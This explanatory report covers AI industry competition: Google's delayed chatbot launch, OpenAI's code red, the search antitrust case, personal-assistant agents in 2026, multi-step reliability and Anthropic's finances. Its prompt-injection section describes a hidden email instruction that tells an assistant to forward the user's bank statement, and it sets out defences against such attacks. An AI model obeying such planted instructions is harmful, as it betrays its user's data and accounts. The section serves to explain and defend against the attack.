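A smaller test of Bing provides firmer evidence of a broken procedure. In June 2024, Microsoft confirmed to The New York Times that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. That meets the first condition, but nothing Microsoft has published shows whether it skipped the board to get ahead of a rival or because someone overlooked the rule.

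### Arrow's replacement effect

Google may have delayed for financial reasons rather than out of unusual concern for safety. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product partly replaces income the monopolist already has. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from an old product and would earn 110 by replacing it with a new one. An entrant with no existing business would earn 60 from the same new product, so it would gain 60 a year, while the incumbent would gain only 10. If development costs the equivalent of 30 a year, the entrant should build the product and the incumbent should not, even though the incumbent would earn more in total by selling it.

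Once the entrant is certain to launch, the incumbent can no longer expect to keep its income of 100. Suppose that income will fall to 30 if it sells only the old product, but to 65 if it also launches the new one. Launching is now worth 65 − 30 = 35, which is more than the cost.

| Company and situation | Income without the new product | Income with it | Gain from launching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
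| Incumbent, no entrant | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| Entrant, incumbent stays with old product | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Incumbent, entrant certain to launch | 30 | 65 | 35 |

After paying for development, the incumbent keeps 35, down from the 100 it began with. It launches anyway because doing nothing would leave it with 30. The incomes of 30 without a launch and 65 with one are assumptions, and other numbers could change the result. If launching raised its income only from 30 to 45, for example, the incumbent would do better not to launch and to let the old business shrink.

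The incumbent might also have launched first. If that would have kept the entrant out, the incumbent should have compared 110 with 30, so the new product would have been worth 80 to it, compared with 60 to the entrant. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument for monopolies in 1982. It applies only if the incumbent expects the threat and can block it, and hardly anyone at Google seems to have expected ChatGPT's success.

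Google's business fits the replacement effect fairly well. It earned money when people clicked on advertisements beside the links, and a chatbot that gave the answer left them less reason to click. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, made this point in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*. The article argued that a public competitor weakened Google's reasons for keeping LaMDA private, which is consistent with the third row of the table.

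However, Google also did not release LaMDA to the public in Google Assistant, where it had much less advertising revenue to lose. Concerns about reputation and safety probably mattered there, as its executives said. The replacement effect may have made it easier for Google to be cautious, since it lost little by waiting while no rival had launched. Once it stood to lose more by waiting, the company accepted risks that it had previously refused.

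### OpenAI's code red

Three years later, OpenAI was the company defending an established product. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and put it into Search the same day. The model beat OpenAI's on standard tests, and Google's share price rose sharply, according to PPC Land. Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users by October, but ChatGPT was still well ahead, with 800 million weekly users.

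On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to staff and called for a "surge" of work to improve ChatGPT (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). The company would postpone advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman also promised that the following week OpenAI would release a new reasoning model that had beaten Gemini 3 in the company's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, described the code red as a push to improve particular areas of the models faster.

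Much of the emergency's effect came from moving people between projects, so it is weaker evidence that rivalry speeds up AI than it first appears. Work on ChatGPT sped up while work on agents slowed down, and agents may be the more important capability. OpenAI had also nearly finished the new model before Altman sent the memo, so the emergency could only have brought its release forward slightly. The delay to advertising was short too. Axios' *6 signs the AI race just entered a new phase* reported in January 2026 that OpenAI would introduce ads within weeks.

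Google's 2022 emergency included a proposal to shorten reviews. The published accounts of OpenAI's memo describe delayed products and a demand for faster improvement, but no cut to safety testing. Such a cut is still possible, because the accounts come from leaks and cover only part of the memo.

### The search antitrust case

A US court has examined how far chatbots threaten Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search by paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks for exclusive default placement. These contracts kept rivals from getting the searches they needed to improve, and discouraged investment in competing products. The replacement effect should be strongest for a protected incumbent like Google.

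In September 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided on remedies in the search case against Google. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) found that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, even though Google had already declared an emergency over ChatGPT. The first witness at the 2025 hearing discussed generative AI as a new source of competition.

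Mehta barred Google from exclusive contracts for its search engine, browser, assistant and Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. He let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for non-exclusive placement. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) dates the final judgment to 5 December 2025. According to MLex, critics thought the remedy let Google off lightly because of AI. But Mehta said he let Google keep Chrome because it had not used the browser to impose the illegal restrictions.

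Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app, also testified at the hearing that no chatbot model ever showed a significant lead and that another company soon overtook any slight improvement. Google had an interest in saying so because it wanted mild remedies, but Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also called the market very competitive, even though OpenAI stood to benefit from stricter remedies. The models differed more in popularity than in quality. OpenAI calculated that ChatGPT had about 85% of the US market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini.

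### AI answers inside search

Google's response to chatbots also changed its search engine. In May 2024, it began a wide US release of AI Overviews, which place a language model's summary of the search results above the links. Some early summaries included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Reid told staff that Google would test carefully and fix problems quickly, but would not hold back features because of "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. This was nearly the opposite of Google's position on Meena.

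The summaries have since become more accurate, although their measured error rate depends on what a tester counts as an error. In early 2026, the start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews for The New York Times on factual questions with known answers and found about nine in ten answers correct. Google objected to the test. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used a stricter standard in 2025, when journalists from 22 broadcasters judged some 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and major inaccuracies in 20%. That study covered chatbots rather than AI Overviews, and most of those chatbots have changed since. Even an error rate of one in ten produces many wrong answers in a product that 1.5 billion people were using by 2025.

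Users seem to accept the answers anyway. By Google's own figures, people who saw AI Overviews searched more and were more satisfied, and US searches rose 1.5% to 2% after their introduction. The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 70,000 Google searches in March 2025 and found that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those with an AI summary, compared with 15% of the others. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, which reports the study, also notes that people ended their session more often after seeing a summary. Some presumably had what they wanted, but clicks don't measure whether the answer was right.

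### How many searches have chatbots taken?

OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT was handling about a fifth as many searches as Google. OpenAI's count left out requests that ChatGPT answered without searching the web. The source of the Google figure is unclear, and a new search on ChatGPT does not necessarily replace one on Google.

Studies that follow the same people over time give a better idea of what chatbots replace. A study by Nicolas Padilla and colleagues, described in UCLA Anderson Review, followed 2,041 Americans who began using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their use of search engines barely changed for about five months, then fell by 21.7% relative to its earlier average. Searches with question words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a particular website held steady.

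*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), a later study, found a larger drop. It followed 45,386 US households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly when a household adopted ChatGPT, then fell to about 39% below their previous average after 20 to 30 weeks. But households chose when to adopt ChatGPT, so something else that changed in their lives at the same time may have contributed to the drop.

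The researchers therefore also examined a change whose date OpenAI chose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Compared with households that had used Gemini, those already using ChatGPT without an account then used it more, but their ordinary searches showed no detectable overall change. Among households that had previously searched less, searches fell by 35.8%. This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than the first, but it measures only the effect of adding web search for people who already used a chatbot.

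Neither study shows a collapse in Google's total traffic. In Shi and colleagues' data, ChatGPT reached at most about 7.9% of active households in a month. If those households searched as much as the average and all cut back by 39%, total searches would fall by about 3%. The figure could be higher now, because more people use chatbots and the study left out phones. At the 2025 hearing, Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he thought chatbots were probably responsible. Apple had a stake in the case because Google pays it for those searches.

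So far, chatbots have taken a larger share of Google's questions than of its income. Padilla and colleagues found that the users they studied saw about as many search advertisements as before, and Google's search advertising revenue was still growing in late 2025. The searches that earn the most are often for things to buy, and the court found that chatbots had not yet taken many of these. Pichai testified that chatbots would undoubtedly answer more of them, citing ChatGPT's launch of a shopping feature. OpenAI has since added advertising too.

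## Why are companies racing to build personal assistants?

A chatbot can recommend a hotel, but the user still has to book it. A personal assistant would book the room, pay for it, add the dates to the user's calendar and email whoever else is coming. To do this, it needs personal information about the user and access to their accounts. The AI industry calls software that carries out a series of actions like this an agent.

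Personal assistants are commercially attractive because an assistant that shops for its user influences which shops the user considers, and so could compete for the most valuable searches. Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, also says that whoever owns the assistant may gain a strong position in everything from product discovery to payment. An OpenAI strategy document from the Google antitrust case, quoted in Open Magazine's *Transforming ChatGPT*, describes a "super assistant" that would become "your interface to the internet".

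### From Knowledge Navigator to Cortana

Companies have been promising such a product for nearly forty years. In 1987, Apple made a short film called *Knowledge Navigator*, in which a professor talks to an assistant on a folding tablet. The assistant, played by an actor in a bow tie, goes through the professor's messages, finds research papers and calls a colleague. Nobody knew how to build this software at the time. Computers could not reliably recognise ordinary speech, and there was no web to search.

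By the time Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, speech recognition was good enough to use. Siri turned the user's words into text, matched the text to one of a limited number of commands, and filled in the details. "Wake me at seven" became the alarm command with the time set to 7:00. But engineers had to build each command by hand, and no single command covered a task like moving a dental appointment to a day when the user isn't travelling, which means checking two sets of dates and choosing a day that fits both.

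Amazon tried to get around this limit with Alexa, which it launched in 2014 on a smart speaker. Amazon let other companies add commands, called skills, and by 2019 there were more than 100,000. But users had to remember what each skill was called and roughly how to phrase a request. The skills were separate programs that could not easily be combined to do a longer task. Most people stuck to music, timers and the weather. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

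Microsoft's Cortana, also launched in 2014, had similar limits, and few people bought the Windows phones it was built into. On other phones, it was an ordinary app without the built-in assistant's access to messages and settings. Microsoft withdrew the phone apps in 2021 and the Windows app in 2023.

In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler argues that personal assistants have always fallen short because the technology was never good enough. Products could handle a demonstration or two but failed at almost everything else.

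Language models removed the need to write each command in advance. A model can interpret an unfamiliar request, divide it into steps, and use a website designed for people, though it may still get a step wrong. Apple demonstrated a more capable Siri in June 2024, then postponed it in March 2025 because it didn't work reliably enough. That July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined an earlier tool for operating websites with another for research. OpenAI has since withdrawn it and directs users to a newer product, ChatGPT Work.

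### The assistants of 2026

A single Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, set off the present race with the free tool now called OpenClaw, which he released in late 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and can manage an inbox, book restaurants and check in for flights. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 to lead its work on personal agents, while OpenClaw continued under a foundation that OpenAI supports, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). OpenClaw was difficult to set up. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) describes such agents as popular with programmers but not yet widely used.

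Google was the first of the large AI developers to announce an always-on agent, according to *Gemini Spark* (2026), published notes on the product. Gemini Spark can answer email, edit documents, and check card statements for hidden subscription fees. It runs on Google's computers, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) states that Spark should ask before it spends money or sends an email. Google renamed the product Task in October.

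SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes a team of agents that share a computer in the cloud. They sign in to the customer's usual software, divide the work, and can learn a routine by watching someone do it once. SpaceXAI first built Grok Bot for its own staff, who used it for sales, invoices and fixing bugs, and it is still meant more for office work than for personal use.

Meta designed Muse for everyone. It works in its own app or in WhatsApp, and can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate a bill. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse asks before sending an email or making a purchase, and pays with a single-use card number so it never has access to the real one.

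OpenAI's dots are agents inside ChatGPT that keep working towards a goal between conversations. The company has added features to them quickly. According to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, OpenAI began letting US subscribers text their dot on 28 October and have it shop for them on 13 November. Before a dot pays, the user sees the shop, the items and the total, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan.

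Apple's rebuilt Siri does less on its own. Exame reports that it can interpret what is on the screen, search messages, emails and photos, and look things up online. It handles some requests on the device and sends others to Apple's servers.

| Assistant | Launch in 2026 | Monthly price in the US | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Spark (now Task) | Announced 19 May, US beta 29 May | From $19.99 since July; before that, only on the dearer Ultra plan | *Gemini Spark* |
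| Grok Bot | 11 August | Included in some plans costing $120 to $300 | KNTS |
| Muse | 8 September | Free, with paid plans at $20 and $100 | Exame |
| Dots | 29 September | Included in Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 | OpenAI |
| Rebuilt Siri | On Apple devices by mid-October | No separate charge, but daily limits on some features | Exame |

Microsoft joined them in September with Autopilot, and Anthropic opened a test version of an agent app, Claude Duet, to paying users on 21 October. A start-up called Instinct, whose assistant makes suggestions without being asked, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, according to Al Bayan. Siegler notes that this proactive approach also caused a backlash over security and trust.

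Public figures on how many people use these assistants are scarce. *The AI Assistant Wars* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Muse was still the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store a month after its launch, while OpenAI's video app Sora had kept that position for only a few days. But a download doesn't show that someone still uses the product or would pay for it. Google's figure of more than 900 million monthly users covers the whole Gemini app, and most of those users could not use Spark when Google published the figure. Spark and dots were also unavailable in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

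Al Bayan reports that Meta's shares rose about 29% in September as optimism about personal assistants grew. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has told investors that he expects billions of people to have a personal agent within five years.

### Memory, accounts and defaults

Companies are in a hurry partly because they think people will settle on one assistant and keep it. An assistant becomes more useful as it learns about its user. Muse, for example, can remember a friend's allergy that the user mentioned once and account for it when planning a dinner. A user who switched to a rival's assistant would have to mention the allergy again.

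Links to other accounts also make an assistant harder to leave. ChatGPT users can connect their email, calendar, bank and medical records, and since September they have been able to sign in to other companies' products with their ChatGPT account. Anyone who leaves has to set up much of this again. The time, data or convenience a user loses by moving to a rival product is called a switching cost.

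Suppose a rival's assistant would be worth $5 a month more to a user, but switching would take ten hours of reconnecting accounts and correcting early mistakes. If the user values that time at $15 an hour, switching costs $150, which would take 30 months to recover, and many people would not bother. Someone choosing their first assistant has to spend those ten hours whichever one they pick, so the extra $5 a month can decide their choice.

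New users are therefore worth more to a company than their first month's subscription. In the 1980s, the economist Paul Klemperer showed that switching costs can make companies compete fiercely for customers at first and charge them more later. Meta's free version of Muse and OpenAI's decision not to count dots towards usage limits for the first month both fit this pattern, although companies also give things away to get people to try them.

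If users find it hard to switch assistants, companies can keep the users they have, but a few companies will dominate only if the largest also find it easier to attract new ones. Otherwise, ten companies could each attract a tenth of users and keep them. The largest could gain this advantage if shops and apps connect to the most popular assistants first, or if their assistants are the default on phones. EMARKETER's *Apple's new Siri AI aims to dominate personal assistant market* (2026) identifies Apple's advantage as billions of devices already in use and the personal data stored on them. The court order in the search case now bars Google from buying exclusive placement for its own assistant.

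Yet default placement has failed before. Siri has come with every new iPhone since 2011, and Microsoft put Cortana on hundreds of millions of PCs, but neither became the way most people got things done. Siegler thinks the rebuilt Siri is still well behind Muse and dots. Chawake (2026), in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, expects Apple's slow release cycle to handicap the agent the company is developing.

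Switching may also become easier. Google already has a help page on importing from other AI platforms into Gemini, and a user can connect the same inbox to two assistants and compare them. Under a settlement with the European Commission, Google must give rival assistants comparable access to Android by July 2027, according to *Gemini Spark*. However, Siegler reports that Amazon has been blocking other companies' agents, which could favour whichever assistant a large shop admits.

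### Do launches take users from rivals?

In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues looked for signs that one company was taking the whole market for AI assistants. The researchers, from McGill University, the University of Maryland and the University of Southern California, used worldwide data from Apple's and Google's app stores on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. They compared the timing of major launches with the growth of the whole category and of competing apps. Launches tended to coincide with growth in the category, and the researchers found little evidence that the leading assistants took users directly from one another.

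Three strategies seemed workable. ChatGPT had by far the largest share of users and earned substantial revenue from them. Gemini earned little directly but supported Google's other products. Claude had far fewer users but earned much more from each.

This is evidence against the idea that the first company to succeed takes everything, but it is weaker evidence that launches do rivals no harm. Suppose one assistant has 80 million users and another has 20 million. The second launches a new feature and grows to 40 million, while the first grows to 85 million. Both have grown, but if the first would otherwise have reached 95 million, the launch left it with 10 million fewer users. To detect this, researchers need a good estimate of how many users it would have had without the launch, which is hard to make in a market growing this quickly. A launch and a rise in downloads may also have a common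 cause, such as a wave of publicity about AI.

App-store data also leave out people who use an assistant through a web browser, and they may count someone as using two apps when that person has stopped using the first but not deleted it. The data end before Spark, Grok Bot, Muse or dots existed. Most people then used chatbots with little access to their accounts, so they had less to lose by switching. Cohen and colleagues expect each strategy to face new risks as growth slows.

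For now, the findings suggest that launching second hurts a company less than many executives fear, but executives act on what they believe about the market. In July, the Indian newspaper Mint described AI companies as competing to become the default intermediary between people and the world.

### Reliability over many steps

The race also affects which problems AI researchers work on. A chatbot that gives a poor answer can try again, but an assistant may have to complete dozens of steps in a row, and one mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing n steps without any mistake is p multiplied by itself n times:

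P = p^n

An assistant that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of completing a 50-step task. To have a 90% chance, it would need to get each step right with probability 0.9^(1/50), or about 99.8%. That means cutting the number of mistakes by nearly four-fifths.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
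| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

This helps explain why assistants could impress in a short demonstration but disappoint in daily use. A SpaceXAI employee quoted in the company's announcement makes the same point about Grok Bot, saying there is "a huge difference between 90% done and 100% done".

The formula is too pessimistic in that it leaves out an assistant's ability to correct its mistakes. If the assistant catches a share c of its mistakes in time, the chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step falls to (1 − p) × (1 − c). For an assistant that is right 99% of the time and catches 80% of its mistakes, that chance is 0.2%, which raises its chance of completing a 50-step task to about 90%. Developers can therefore make an assistant more reliable by teaching it to check its work, even if it makes just as many mistakes at first. Checking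 helps less with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

Asking the user for approval is another way to catch mistakes, but it takes time, and people tire of it. OpenAI reports that more than 70% of users who connected medical or fitness data to ChatGPT chose to let it use the data without asking each time. In September, the company began allowing low-risk actions by default for new health connections. The more customers dislike these interruptions, the more a company gains from a model that makes fewer mistakes.

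### Memory, tools and computer use

Assistants need a memory that lasts between conversations. They have to pick out what matters and update it when it changes, because an outdated address, for example, is worse than none. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT 'Dreaming V3' Memory* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's own tests of factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% in 2026. Digital Applied cites no outside confirmation of these scores, and even in 2026 ChatGPT failed to recall about one fact in six correctly.

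A model needs tools to act. The simplest is a direct connection to another program, which lets the model send a structured request such as "list Tuesday's appointments" and receive a structured reply. Many companies now build these connections to a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, so one connection can work with several assistants. Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026) reports that the assistant gained connections to Canva, Instacart and OpenTable in July, more than a month after its launch.

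Many websites have no such connection, so assistants also need to operate a screen, which developers call computer use. The model takes a screenshot, works out where the buttons are, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. This can in principle work with any program. But according to Anthropic's guidance, quoted by VentureBeat, it is much slower and more error-prone than a direct connection, so Claude uses it only as a last resort. In February, Anthropic said its newest model still lagged behind the people most skilled at using computers but was improving remarkably quickly (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says New AI Model Is Better at Using Computers* (2026)).

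### Prompt injection

An assistant that reads email and websites reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text so that the model follows them instead of its user's. For example, an email might contain white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement. If the user, who sees only an ordinary message, asks for a summary, the assistant also reads the hidden instruction and may follow it.

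The attack works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as tokens. Developers can label the two and train the model to ignore commands in the material, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them. OpenAI warned in 2025 that attacks on its agent could do more damage because the agent could act directly on sites where the user had logged in (Kobie, in *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*). Anthropic told users of its Cowork agent that it had built defences but that agent safety was still "an active area of development", according to Fortune (2026).

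Ordinary mistakes happen more or less by chance, but an attacker can keep trying. If a hidden instruction works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 99% success rate, which would be excellent for booking restaurants, is therefore poor protection for a bank account.

Developers also limit what a deceived model can do. Meta runs a second agent, Sentinel, separately from Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it. Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, so a hidden instruction cannot make it reveal one. Google's warnings show how far these measures still have to go. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* advises people to avoid sensitive tasks, and *Gemini Spark* quotes another warning that the assistant may "make purchases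 or share your data with third parties unexpectedly". (Some released assistants have already had security failures.)

### Which of this research makes AI more capable?

Work on long tasks, tools and computer use has the clearest benefits for AI in general. A model that can complete 50 steps to arrange a holiday has learned to plan, keep track of what it has done and recover from mistakes. It needs the same abilities to write software or run an experiment. Meta's September update to its Muse Spark model improved performance on both coding and agent tasks, and the company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said many of the improvements would help personal agents (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026)).

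Teaching a model to find the relevant fact in a long record is useful well beyond assistants, but memory features such as storing a user's shoe size in a database are not. Payment cards, purchase protection and connections to restaurant booking sites make an assistant more useful without making its model more capable.

Resistance to prompt injection is mainly a safety improvement. Resisting hidden commands doesn't make a model better at mathematics or biology, and a separate program that blocks suspicious actions leaves the model unchanged. But this work can speed up AI development indirectly, because people will give an assistant more to do once they trust it with their accounts. Companies also have a commercial reason to fund this safety research, since few customers want an assistant that strangers can control.

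Demand for assistants may have sped up this research less than one would expect from the number of launches. Siegler points out that coding became the first large market for agents, and Anthropic's coding product led to its agent for general office work. Developers would probably have made agents better at long tasks and tool use for programmers even if nobody had wanted a personal assistant. OpenAI runs dots on its frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, but Siegler was impressed by how good Muse was without a model of that standard. Muse's early popularity gives Meta's rivals a reason to improve the software around their models and make it easier to use, as well as to train better models.

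## How does money from customers become faster research?

A developer can spend its customers' money on research, but it can also spend it on serving them, share it with the cloud companies that resell its models, or give it up by cutting prices. In older industries, economists have measured how strongly innovation follows sales. For AI, the best evidence is the accounts in Anthropic's prospectus.

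### Horseshoes and new drugs

The American economist Jacob Schmookler made the classic case that demand drives invention in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He counted patents in industries such as railways over many decades and compared them with investment in those industries. The two rose and fell together, and railway patents tended to change direction after investment did, as would happen if inventors were responding to investment. One of his examples was the horseshoe, an ancient technology. Americans kept patenting improvements to it through the late nineteenth century and lost interest only when engines began to replace horses.

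But good inventions also raise sales, so a link between patents and markets doesn't show which caused the other. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem by studying changes in the American drug market caused by shifts in the population's age, which drug companies can't control. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the market for some kinds of drug grew and the market for others shrank, regardless of what scientists were discovering.

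For each category of drug, they calculated a potential market by adding up the age groups:

M(c, t) = u(c, 1)·n(1, t) + u(c, 2)·n(2, t) + …

u(c, a) measures how much people in age group a typically spend on category c, and n(a, t) is the size of that group at time t. (Their main version used the group's total income instead of its headcount.) They held u fixed, so the market changed only because the population did. They compared market size with the number of new drugs that US regulators approved between 1970 and 2000, allowing for lasting differences between categories and for changes that affected all of them. A 1% larger market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

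Suppose 50 million people in their fifties spend $100 a year each on heart drugs and everyone else spends $2 billion in total, for a market of $7 billion. If the number of people in their fifties grows by 10%, the market grows by about 7%, to $7.5 billion. Acemoglu and Linn's estimate implies that companies would then introduce nearly 30% more new heart drugs. Later work found a much weaker response. Pierre Dubois and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), used sales data from several countries to estimate that a 1% larger market brings only about 0.23% more new drugs, or under 2% more in this example. Both studies found that companies respond to market size, but their estimates of how much differ widely.

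The same motive applies to AI developers, who also pay for research before they know what it will earn. But a drug treats only a few conditions, whereas one language model can serve many markets, so the money that programmers pay can improve the same model that answers questions about tax. Patents protect a drug for years, while a lead in AI may last only months, which makes each advance worth less but gives the company a reason to start on the next. The drug studies also compare categories with one another, so part of the effect they found may come from researchers moving between diseases, and the total amount of research may have changed less. AI developers can likewise respond to demand by moving engineers from video to coding.

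AI also has no equivalent of an ageing population, which raises demand for some products whether or not they improve. Anthropic's sales grew partly because its models improved, so its accounts can show who paid for its research but can't prove that the sales caused it.

### From investors' money to customers' money

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October, shows revenue of $4.59 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, so sales covered about 36% of operating costs. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, which means sales covered about 96% of those costs.

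The same calculation works for shorter periods, using the quarterly results in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and the early 2025 figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share covered by sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June 2025 | $1.16bn | $3.30bn | 35% |
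| All of 2025 | $4.59bn | $12.65bn | 36% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73bn | $6.40bn | 74% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56bn | $10.58bn | 109% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96bn | $17.52bn | 97% |

Investors paid for most of Anthropic's work in 2025, and customers were paying for nearly all of it by the following spring. The fall in the last quarter is slightly misleading because Anthropic's costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, sales would again have covered about 109% of costs. Anthropic's much larger net losses, such as $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, are also a poor guide to research spending. Most of that loss came from loans that investors can exchange for shares, which accountants record as costing Anthropic more when its value rises.

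Investors have given Anthropic far more money than it has used. By the end of June, it had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures quoted by thezvi. The $9.4 billion difference is roughly what the company had spent in five years beyond what customers paid. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its founders then sold shares worth more than $107 billion in November. About $2 billion of that went to the founders.

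Investors in 2025 were paying for future sales, which turned out to be higher than they expected. That November, Anthropic was reportedly planning for revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026 (The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025)). A company raising money has reason to forecast optimistically, but Anthropic's revenue exceeded that figure in the first six months of 2026.

Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude, or 36 cents per dollar of sales. Compute to serve paying customers took about 15 cents of each dollar, and sales, marketing and fees to partners took another 20 cents. Salaries and other costs took most of the rest.

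Part of the partners' share also pays for research, but on AI models that the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are developing themselves. The three companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue through their cloud marketplaces and kept a fee. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year.

### New models and lower prices

A developer has to keep releasing models to sustain this income. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to users disliking several versions of Claude Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He expects Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, to restore its growth. Other possible explanations include a seasonal dip in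 use and the difficulty of more than doubling sales every three months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for the company's products is approaching its limit.

New models also tend to be cheaper to use. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1, also released in September, cut the cost of typical work by about 25%. Both savings came from lower prices and greater efficiency, and Anthropic says it preserved its profit margins. But Nolan reports that discounts and price cuts on new versions reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason.

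Competition can reduce the money available for research, because it passes some of the gains from better models to customers through lower prices. Lower prices can also bring in more customers. OpenAI told investors that usage rose after it cut the prices of its cheaper models, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). But revenue rises only if usage grows enough to more than offset the price cut. After a 40% cut, customers must buy about 67% more just to keep revenue the same, since 0.6 × 1.67 is roughly 1.

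### Paying for chips years ahead

Anthropic has to buy computing capacity well in advance, so it can't turn this month's sales into research chips next month. It told investors that its income in early 2026 depended on capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. It is now signing contracts for the chips it will use in 2028, based on what it thinks customers will want by then.

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. By early November 2026, its commitments and leases together came to about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. It must spend $70 billion of this within 12 months (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). At its July to September rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year,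 slightly less than those payments alone. It has plenty of cash to cover the difference for a while, but it can keep meeting its commitments only if sales keep growing quickly.

Some of the total is more binding than the rest. Anthropic must make its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. It also agreed to rent NVIDIA chips from SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion, but either side can leave that agreement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

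Lenders have also begun to finance chips that future customers are expected to pay for. Hindustan Times describes a deal called Big Sky, in which a company created for the purpose borrowed $35 billion, bought chips and rented them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, guaranteed most of the debt. Anthropic gets the compute without borrowing the money itself, and the lenders depend on revenue from its customers to cover the rent.

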